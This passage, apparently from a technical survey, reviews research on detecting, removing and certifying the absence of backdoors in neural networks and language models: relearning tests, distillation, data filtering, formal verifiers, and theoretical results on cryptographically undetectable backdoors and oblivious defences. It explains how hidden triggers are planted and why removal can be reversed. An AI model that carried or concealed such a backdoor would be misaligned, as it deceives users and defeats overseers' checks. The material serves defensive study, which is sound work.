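If a backdoor has only one trigger, researchers can't retrain the model on some triggers and test it on others. Researchers who build their own test models could avoid this problem by planting many triggers. For example, they could plant 50 tags, assign each at random to one of four odd replies, and then try to remove all 50 behaviours. They would then retrain the model on 40 of the tags and test it on the other ten. By luck alone, the model would give the assigned reply to six or more of the ten only about 2 percent of the time. Bouger and colleagues came closest to this design, with up to eight backdoors in each model, but they did not retrain the models.

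The random assignment is essential. If the condition is instead that the user is politically conservative, retraining the network to show the behaviour with some conservative users teaches a rule that even a network that never had the behaviour would apply to other conservative users. Testing on held-out users then can't show whether the behaviour was removed, unless the results are compared with those from a control network.

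A developer with only one tag and no clean network can use a second tag as a partial control. They retrain one copy of the treated model to insult users on "heron-7" and another to do so on "finch-2", which has never been a trigger. Both copies start out equally good at writing insults, so if "heron-7" works sooner, and the two tags are otherwise equally easy to learn, something specific to "heron-7" has probably survived. If both take equally long, the model may still have a leftover switch for insults that retraining can connect to either tag, which only a comparison with a clean network would reveal.

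### Networks with readable weights

Nobody can read a large model's weights well enough to check a retraining test against them. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks that people can read. Each network receives a list of true and false values and has to answer "yes" if any of several clauses holds, for example if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true. After training, the clauses are visible in the first-layer weights. A clause is a condition on the input, so making the network forget one resembles removing a backdoor.

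Kodama and colleagues compared three methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on it, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network. Distillation trains a new, randomly initialised network to copy the original network's answers on data without the target clause. They set up each method so that the resulting network didn't recognise the target clause but still recognised the others. The table shows the median number of retraining steps until the network again recognised the target clause in 80 percent of cases, with a limit of 60.

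| Removal method | Retrained on the target clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never got there) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never got there) |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never |

The weights explain the first two rows, because they show that gradient ascent and the task vector inhibited the target clause without erasing it. The pattern for the clause was almost unchanged, with a cosine distance of at most 0.02 from the original (0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated). For the distilled network, the distance was about 1, but a new network's neurons take on different roles and would probably differ this much even if it did encode the clause. Its slower relearning and its failure to recover the clause from examples of the other clauses are better evidence that the clause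 was removed.

After task-vector removal, retraining on the other clauses also moved the weights mostly along the line between their erased and original values. Kodama and colleagues measured the share of the change that lay along this line for each neuron and clause. It averaged between 0.91 and 1.00, whereas random changes would give about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of four to eight inputs. The measure doesn't show which way the weights moved along the line, but the return of the clause suggests that they moved back towards the original. The same may have happened in the Llama models whose backdoor returned after training without hateful replies, although nobody can yet read their weights in the same way.

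### Distilling into a new network

Lee and colleagues used distillation to remove abilities from language models. They first applied an ordinary removal method, then trained a network with random initial weights to copy the treated model's outputs. The new network relearned the removed ability much more slowly than the treated model, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Because it had learned only from the treated model's outputs, it did not acquire the internal mechanisms that no longer affected them.

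How well distillation protects against retraining depends on the model being distilled. In the arithmetic experiments, one removal method left a model that still solved 6.8 percent of the unwanted problems and only 62 percent of the wanted ones. Distilling that model gave less protection than distilling one that solved 1.3 percent of the unwanted problems and 80 percent of the wanted ones.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the treated one and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

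θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_treated + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old network to discard. A higher α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest, the method resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It was less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. Relearning hazardous knowledge became slower, but the score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5 percent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think this was because they could afford only a very short repair.

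In an earlier paper, *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained backdoored classifiers on randomly chosen wrong labels until they forgot both their normal task and the backdoor, then retaught the normal task with clean data. This method doesn't require knowing the trigger. However, its main measure, the gap between normal accuracy and attack success rate, depends only on the classifiers' outputs.

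Distillation could remove an unknown backdoor if the prompts used for copying never contain its trigger, because the new network would not be trained on the target behaviour. It offers less protection against a broad condition that some of those prompts meet, because the new network would learn the behaviour too.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A network that never learned something has no remnant of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, or 8 to 9 percent of the documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of other abilities.

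O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as much as models protected by later training. The latter had learned to scramble their activations when the subject came up. Training on even ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid this protection, but it had no effect on the filtered models. Shilov and colleagues likewise found filtering harder to undo than treatment after training.

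O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps is not many for someone who can already run 100. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The filtered models could also use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

Filtering may help less with conditional behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as being rude. Insulting a user takes no rare knowledge, so the developer would need to recognise and filter out the examples that link the insult to the tag.

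### Whether fast relearning shows a remnant

Retraining can also teach a network something new, so a quick return of the behaviour may reflect general ability. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using Phi-1.5, a model released before the fictional authors in their test were invented. They trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, and its accuracy on questions about the others improved significantly, probably because it had picked up patterns in how the questions were written. A tester who saw the same improvement in a treated model could mistake it for the return of forgotten facts.

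This objection is a good reason to use a control, but it does not explain the largest effects. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a model whose accuracy on hazardous biology questions had fallen to 29.9 percent after treatment. Training on five examples from outside the forgotten material raised it to 62.4 percent, near its original 64.4. Five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions. Deeb and Roger could run a never-taught control only for the birthdays, because the model already knew the other facts. Still, accidental patterns are also unlikely to explain a recovery of 88 percent.

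The test is less sensitive for a simple backdoor, because a clean network's general ability lets it learn the behaviour quickly too. A clean network that can already write insults needs few examples to learn to write one when a tag appears. Its curve therefore also rises early, and the gap between the two curves may be only a few training steps. A tester would need a low learning rate, frequent measurements and repeated runs to detect that gap.

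The removal treatment may also change how fast a network learns, so a better control is a clean network that has gone through the same treatment. If the backdoored network still learns the behaviour faster than this control, general ability is a poor explanation, because both networks have it.

A slow return can also be misleading, because some treatments are designed to make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger tested one such treatment and recovered the information by trying a wider range of learning rates and training lengths. Even if such a treatment withstood every attempt at retraining, the information could still be in the weights, and a secret phrase might still bring it out.

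## Formal certificates that no trigger exists

A formal certificate covers every trigger in a defined set, including triggers that nobody has tried, which output tests, probes and retraining tests can all miss. Researchers have produced such certificates for small image classifiers, but existing proofs for large language models cover only one prompt at a time.

### Carrying bounds through a network

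A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a set. It can't run the network on infinitely many inputs, so it calculates a range for each neuron's value, layer by layer.

Suppose an attacker can set the brightness x of one pixel anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rest of the image stays the same. A small network computes

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x), z = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5,

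where ReLU(y) equals y when y is positive and 0 otherwise. The network gives the image the attacker's label if z is above 0, so the verifier has to show that z never exceeds 0.

The simplest method uses intervals. Since x lies between 0 and 1, both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Their sum is then at most 2, and z is at most 0.5. Because 0.5 is above 0, this bound does not prove that no trigger exists. In fact z never exceeds −0.5, since h₁ reaches 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ only when x is 0. The interval method bounds each neuron separately, so it allows for both being 1 at once.

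One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If 2x − 1 is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so z is at most −0.5. If 2x − 1 is negative, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so z is again at most −0.5. The two cases cover every x, so the property holds.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a linear expression instead of a constant. For y between −1 and 1, ReLU(y) is at most (y + 1)/2. This gives h₁ ≤ x and h₂ ≤ 1 − x, so the sum is at most 1 and z is at most −0.5, without splitting. But linear bounds are also loose in places. At x = 0.5, both neurons are 0, while the bounds allow each to be 0.5. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer.

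Most leading verifiers therefore combine the two remedies in a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate linear bounds, and if these are inconclusive, they pick an unstable neuron, one whose bounds don't settle whether its input is positive or negative. They then split the problem into those two cases and repeat the process on each. The procedure ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 unstable neurons could produce about a billion cases.

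### The cost of exact answers

No known method avoids this growth for every network. Deciding whether any input in a set violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a given input for a violation is quick, but a method that always decided quickly whether a violating input exists would also give a quick method for every other problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the open question of P versus NP.

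Test problems from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, show where the difficulty comes from. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks that encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a formula made of short clauses. One hidden layer of c + 2v neurons is enough for v variables and c clauses. Part of the network evaluates the formula, and the rest rejects inputs other than 0 and 1. If such a network showed the target behaviour whenever the formula was true, its triggers would be the formula's solutions, so certifying that it has no trigger would mean proving that the formula has no solution.

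Until October 2026, many results about hard problems relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI then proved the hypothesis false, as Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026). Exponential lower bounds on verification that relied on the hypothesis are therefore no longer established. NP-completeness is unaffected because it never depended on the hypothesis.

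The refutation makes little practical difference to verifiers. According to *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (Aaronson, 2026), the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√(log n)), where n measures the size of the problem. For n = 1,000,000, the exponent is still about 270,000, ignoring constant factors.

These results concern the worst case, and many actual networks are easier to verify. Verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. Any proof they produce is valid, but they may fail to prove a true property.

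### Certifying triggers of a given size

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) applies bound propagation to backdoors in image classifiers. Pham and Sun define a trigger as a rectangular patch that replaces the same pixels with the same content in every image. They aim to prove that no patch of a given shape has an attack success rate of θ or more.

Proving that a patch fails on every image would be too strict, because a patch may fool the network on a few images without being a useful backdoor. Pham and Sun therefore combine proofs about patches with random sampling of images:

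1. The verifier draws K images at random and picks a position for the patch.
2. It lets the pixels in the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps the other pixels of each image fixed. Linear bounds then give conditions that the patch must meet to produce the attacker's label on each image.
3. A constraint solver looks for one patch that meets the conditions for all K images. If none exists at any position, the verifier has proved the set of images safe.
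4. The verifier repeats this with new sets of images until a statistical test reaches a decision.

The conditions in step 2 are looser than the network's real behaviour, so the solver may find a patch that doesn't work. The verifier then uses optimisation to search for one that does. If this search finds none, the set counts as unproved.

The statistical test uses the fact that a patch with success rate θ works on all K random images with probability θ^K. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is 59 percent, so if such a patch existed, the verifier could prove at most 41 percent of the sets safe. If it proves clearly more than that, there is probably no such patch. In one example with these values and error rates of 1 percent, the test took 95 sets to reach a decision for label 0 and 188 for label 2. Since 95 is the minimum possible with those settings, the verifier must have proved every set safe for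 label 0.

Choosing K involves a compromise. With K = 1, the verifier would often find a patch that fools the single image, and the result would be inconclusive. With K = 30, it would have to prove more than 96 percent of the sets safe, and each proof would take longer.

The final certificate applies to one network, one target label and one patch shape. It gives sufficient evidence, at the chosen error rates, that no patch of that shape reaches the success rate θ. The proof covers every patch of that shape, but the result is statistical over images because only a sample of them is checked. An ordinary output test also samples inputs, but it requires the tester to know the trigger, while this method requires only the trigger's shape.

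Pham and Sun tested the method on 51 networks trained on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Most of the networks had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The patch was 3 by 3 pixels, so it could go in 676 positions. They first ran the proof step alone on 100 images for each network and label, leaving out images that the network misclassified or that already had the target label. It succeeded in 455 of 510 cases, including all those for the six largest networks. Success rules out only patches that work on every one of the images, and a backdoor that works 95 percent of the time could easily fail on one.

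They ran the full method on six of the smaller networks. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, it certified three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. The two networks with tanh activations did much worse because the bounds for tanh are less precise. Checking a single label took nearly six hours on average for a network with about 50,000 weights. Runs that required a bound of 80 percent instead of 90 took even longer and often hit the time limit.

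In one network with no planted backdoor, the method found patches that produced the labels 2 and 5 at least 80 percent of the time. The certificate concerns what a patch can do to the network, whatever the cause, so it also covers conditional behaviours that arise without an attacker.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on poisoned data. The backdoor worked in 33 of them, and the search recovered the planted white square in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average. But they issued certificates only for networks trained on clean data. The same procedure would work on a network whose backdoor a developer has tried to remove, but they did not test this.

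The certificate doesn't cover a trigger that changes with the image, such as a realistic reflection. For triggers of irregular shape, Pham and Sun suggest certifying a square large enough to contain them. This is safe only if the pixels in the square outside the trigger are the same in every image, because the solver looks for a single patch that fits all the images. If the trigger leaves those pixels unchanged, the contents of the square differ from image to image, and the proof could miss the trigger.

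### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved since 2022. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using the AI model Claude, came second with 3,108. Ladner and colleagues list eleven teams for 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight for the year before.

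The sizes of the networks in the 2026 problems vary widely:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values |
| Image generators joined to a network that checks the image | 0.5–68 million | 5 numbers |
| Classifiers for small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | All pixel values |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | All 3,072 pixel values, by up to 1/255 |
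| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 numbers |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Changing one pixel leaves most neurons in a large network stable, so the verifier has few neurons to split into cases. The vision transformers are the closest in design to language models, but verification researchers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. Most of the image problems also allow only slight changes to a given image, whereas a certificate against triggers must cover patches with any content.

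Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard programs keep all the weights and bound coefficients on one processor. They adapt methods from large-scale training to divide this data among several processors. This makes it feasible to verify larger networks but doesn't tighten loose bounds.

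Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add a term to the training error that penalises neurons for responding differently to an image and a slightly altered copy. This leaves fewer unstable neurons. They tested the method on networks with 0.16 to 2.4 million parameters. For a handwritten-digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 97 percent of test cases when each pixel could change by 0.1, and 46 percent when it could change by 0.2. The best of three other training methods reached 95 and 2 percent. Accuracy stayed at 99 percent, but handwritten digits are easy to classify.

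Classifiers trained for provable stability lose a lot of accuracy on harder images. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255, a standard-width classifier was right on 84 percent of images and provably stayed right under every allowed change on 66 percent. At 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. Even for these networks and similar ones trained on another dataset, α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds in 5 percent of 60,000 cases.

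A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. In the 2026 competition, the winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a deployed network's result can differ from the verifier's when a case is very close to the boundary. The competition's organisers would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check.

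### Language models

Of the networks in the competition, the sentence classifiers in the table come closest to handling language. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. It proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box containing the numbers for a sentence's known rewordings. The proof doesn't cover the language model, or any rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

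*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) propagates bounds through complete pretrained language models, BERT-tiny and GPT-2, but both are very small by current standards. The certificates also hold only in a small neighbourhood of a given input. A trigger such as "heron-7" replaces or adds whole tokens, which usually moves the input far outside that neighbourhood.

A direct counterpart to Pham and Sun's method would reserve a few token positions and let each hold any token in the vocabulary. The verifier could enclose all the tokens' embeddings in one box, but the bounds would then also have to hold for the vast number of points in the box that correspond to no token, and they would get looser with every layer. Checking each combination of tokens separately would avoid this, but a ten-token tag has far too many combinations to check.

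The length and randomness of a language model's replies also make certification harder. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives these as reasons why existing verification methods don't carry over easily, and instead calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. Because this is only a lower bound, it can show that the prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

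Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate both a lower and an upper bound. Their program builds a tree of possible replies to a prompt, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a fixed checker judges each complete reply. Suppose that, for a tagged prompt, the program has completed polite replies with a total probability of 90 percent and insults with a total of 2 percent. The remaining 8 percent could be either, so the probability of an insult is between 2 and 10 percent. The bounds tighten as the program explores more replies, and they are valid whenever it stops.

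This method works on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters because the program runs the model normally instead of bounding what it would do on other inputs, but for that reason each result covers only one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues sample prompts from a population to extend the results to it, but this again gives a statistical bound, which can miss a rare trigger. A developer who knows the tag can use the method to get a guaranteed range for a tagged prompt instead of repeatedly sampling replies to it, but can't use it to show that no other tag works.

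### Certificates about the training process

If the finished network is too large to verify, a developer may still be able to prove something about its training. Some training methods provably limit the effect of a few poisoned examples. A simple version divides the training data among 100 models and takes a majority vote of their answers. A fixed rule assigns each example to a model without regard to the other examples, so each poisoned example can affect only one vote. Suppose that 70 models answer a tagged prompt politely and 30 with an insult. If the data contains at most 19 poisoned examples, removing them could change at most 19 votes, so the polite answer would still win by at least 51 to 49.

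Pham and Sun discuss an earlier method, from 2020, that instead adds random noise and certifies the prediction for one image at a time. It could certify images only against two-pixel triggers, on a toy two-layer network with two labels, after rounding every input to 0 or 1. The 2020 paper concluded that existing methods of this kind had limited effectiveness against backdoors.

Such a certificate compares the trained model with the one that the same procedure would have produced without the poison. It doesn't show that either model behaves well. If the model learns from thousands of ordinary examples to insult users after a certain date, the certificate is still valid. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the attacker added more examples than it allows for, and a company that has downloaded a finished model can't apply it.

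Another kind of test checks whether a provider has deleted someone's data. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song et al., 2020), users plant their own backdoors. Each user picks a secret trigger, such as four pixels, and a target label, and applies both to part of their data before handing it over. After asking for deletion, the user sends the model new inputs with the trigger. If the provider trained the current model without the user's data, the trigger should produce the target label only by chance.

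Let q be the trigger's success rate if the provider deleted the user's data, and p its success rate if the provider kept the data. Suppose q is 10 percent, and a user queries the model 30 times and accuses the provider if the trigger works ten or more times. The user will wrongly accuse an honest provider about 0.05 percent of the time. If p is 95 percent, a dishonest provider has almost no chance of escaping detection. Users can estimate p by trying their trigger before they ask for deletion, and q by trying a different trigger that the model has never seen.

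In Sommer and colleagues' experiments, 5 percent of users took part and put the trigger in half of their data. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 96 percent of the time when the model had trained on the user's data and 8 percent when it had not. They also tested a provider that kept the data and tried to hide this with a backdoor defence called Neural Cleanse. The rates were then 76 and 11 percent, which still allowed a reliable test. On the hardest of the four image datasets, the rate for retained data fell to 67 percent, and the provider would have escaped detection about 5 times in 100,000.

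These error rates apply only to the defences tested. A provider with a better way of suppressing unknown backdoors could keep the data and still pass, because the test measures only outputs. Sommer and colleagues also limit their claim to the model that users can query, since the provider may keep the data elsewhere.

Even when the provider has deleted the data, the test covers only the user's own trigger. The same model may contain different backdoors that came from other people's data.

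## What theory says about undetectable behaviours and removal without detection

A better verifier might certify a large network that current ones cannot, but cryptographers have shown that no efficient test can tell certain backdoored models from clean ones if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Other theorems show that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without being able to detect it.

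### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor and keep a secret key to it. Anyone with the key could get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The bank is unlikely to find the backdoor by measuring the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications, because these almost never contain the right changes.

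The definition of undetectability compares two training procedures. Train is the honest one. Backdoor returns a classifier together with a key, which turns any input into a nearby input that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|P(T flags a model from Backdoor) − P(T flags a model from Train)|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. This resembles the total variation distance used earlier to bound what a probe can find, but it counts only efficient tests. A test with unlimited time might always tell the two kinds of model apart.

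Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two versions of the result, which differ in what the tester can see. In the black-box version, the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. This version works for any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The backdoor's condition is therefore easy to check, but without the key nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. A defender who has caught several triggered inputs still can't use them to make new ones, and so can't test for the rest. These backdoors can also survive further training by gradient descent.

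In the white-box version, the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proofs cover two simple training methods, random Fourier features and a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The attacker uses the prescribed method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors can survive gradient descent, and whether tampering with the random numbers could also plant backdoors under more popular training methods.

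### What this means for certificates

Suppose that an ideal training method always produces classifiers that no small change to the input can fool, and that an attacker has a white-box undetectable backdoor for this method. A sound robustness verifier never certifies a backdoored classifier, because a small change to the input can flip its output. If the verifier is also efficient, it can certify only a negligible share of the clean classifiers, even though all of them are robust. Otherwise, its verdicts could be used to efficiently distinguish clean classifiers from backdoored ones, which would contradict undetectability.

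Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say this reasoning applies to any robust training method anyone may develop. They are right for a verifier that only sends queries, because the signature-based backdoor works for every classifier. For a verifier that reads the weights, the conclusion depends on whether a white-box backdoor exists for that training method.

The certificates that Pham and Sun obtained for small image classifiers do not contradict undetectability. Undetectability describes how tests perform as models grow, so it does not apply to a single small network, and complete verifiers may take exponential time.

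Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a client could also prevent the tampering by supplying the random numbers and requiring a proof that the company ran the training algorithm correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach is also much harder to apply when the client hires the company for its expertise and not just its computers.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

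An efficient algorithm for every problem in NP would break the cryptography behind these results. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026 (Lance Fortnow, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not provide one. *The Exponential Time Refutation* explains that the method used gives nothing new for problems such as travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

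The black-box backdoor needs a secure signature scheme, but the attacker can choose which one. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced may affect some schemes, but the two companies say the US post-quantum standards are unaffected (*An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography*, 2026).

The backdoor for random Fourier features relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm exploits algebraic structure that makes lattice encryption more efficient to implement, and that it has an advantage only at sizes far beyond those in use.

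The 2022 backdoor relies on generic lattices, which lack this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that Anthropic reported no better attack on generic lattices, and that other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for their security. The lattice assumption therefore looks at least as sound as it did in 2022.

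The backdoor for ReLU networks relies on the assumption that a different problem, planted clique, is hard to solve. The task is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. CIRG assessed only lattices, so its conclusions don't extend to this assumption.

### A game with a random trigger

A defender who monitors a model in use has more information than the bank, because they also see the input the model is about to answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this situation as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The models in the game are functions from an agreed class that output 0 or 1.

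1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from the distribution.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender sees a full description of the function and has to say which case it is.

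The attacker knows the defender's method. If f* breaks the rule in step 3, the defender wins whenever the coin toss selects it.

If the trigger were not random, the defender would have no chance in general, because the attacker could take two functions that disagree on a few inputs, pick one of those inputs as the trigger, and call either function the original.

It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger, x*. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 on another random input. The attacker would then have removed a backdoor instead of adding one, and the defender would see f* answer 0 on x*, as a clean function does on nearly every random input.

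A small example shows how the outcome depends on the class. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and ε is 1 percent, so the attacker may change at most ten answers. The class consists of threshold functions, which return 1 at or above some number and 0 below it, and the attacker's original threshold is 500. If the trigger is 730, f* must return 0 there, so its threshold must be above 730. That changes at least 231 answers, well over the limit of ten. Only the 20 triggers from 490 to 509 allow a valid backdoor. A defender who always answers "clean" therefore loses only 1 percent of the time, when the trigger is one of these 20 and the coin toss selects f*.

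Now let the class contain every possible table of 1,000 answers. The attacker fills in the original table at random and flips only the answer for x*. The result is another random table, so the defender can do no better than guess.

The two classes differ in their VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which a class can fit every pattern of answers. It is 1 for the thresholds and 1,000 for the tables. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best win probability a defender can guarantee is

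max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ stands for an unspecified constant factor. A defender with unlimited computing time can therefore win reliably if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

The defender trains many new functions on random inputs labelled by the suspect function. The new functions then vote on the input in question, x*, and the defender flags the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect function. Each training set has to be small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs whose answers the attacker changed. With ε at one in a million and d = 100, a set of about 200,000 inputs contains a changed answer at most about 20 percent of the time. A function learned from a set without changed answers is wrong about x* at most 0.05 percent of the time. With a few thousand votes, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 0.15 percent.

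ARC says the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, so for a model with 8 billion parameters, ε would have to be far below one in 8 billion. A tag that appears in one prompt in a million is much too common for the theorem to guarantee anything. The guarantee may be too pessimistic, because networks often learn from fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, which would also help the defender.

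### When the defender's time is limited

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the defender can use it instead, and the defence is then efficient too.

A class of functions can be easy to defend against backdoors even when no efficient algorithm can learn it. Christiano and colleagues show this with a large collection of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. Because of this disagreement, the attacker can't find a valid backdoor, so defence is trivial. The paper also builds a class in which the attacker always has a valid backdoor and defence is still easier than learning.

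Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2^−k. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−40. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and one at depth b in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on every input that follows the same two paths. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40 to keep the disagreement within ε.

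The attacker chose the original tree before seeing the trigger, and a random input reaches depth 20 or more with a probability of at most 1,000 × 2^−20, or about 0.1 percent. So a is below 20 and b is above 20 in nearly all cases. The defender can raise an alarm whenever an input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more, which takes a single run of the tree and no learning.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer. The defence may be hard to extend to other classes of function. As an example, they give a logical formula with a backdoor that changes its answer on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so a defender who checks the gates one by one will see nothing unusual on the trigger. Simplifying the formula before checking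 it might expose the backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks. Their proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, a program that scrambles circuits so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from. The attacker changes a circuit's answer on one input, the trigger, and scrambles the altered circuit. An efficient defender then does only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

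Cryptographers constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions, one of which concerns elliptic curves. If the weaknesses announced in December 2026 turn out to affect elliptic curves in general, that assumption would no longer support the construction's security. The theorem would still apply to any other secure obfuscator.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. A function is random self-reducible if its answer for any input can be computed from its answers for random inputs.

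Linear functions have this property. Suppose that the correct answers follow f(x) = 3x, where all arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The suspect model answers correctly except on the trigger, 40, where it gives 0 instead of 19. Because f is linear,

f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u)

for every u. To find f(40), the defender picks u at random from 0 to 100 and asks the model about 40 + u and u. If u is 77, the first question is 117, which is 16 modulo 101. The model answers 48 for 16 and 29 for 77, and 48 − 29 = 19. The defender has the right answer without knowing that 40 was a trigger.

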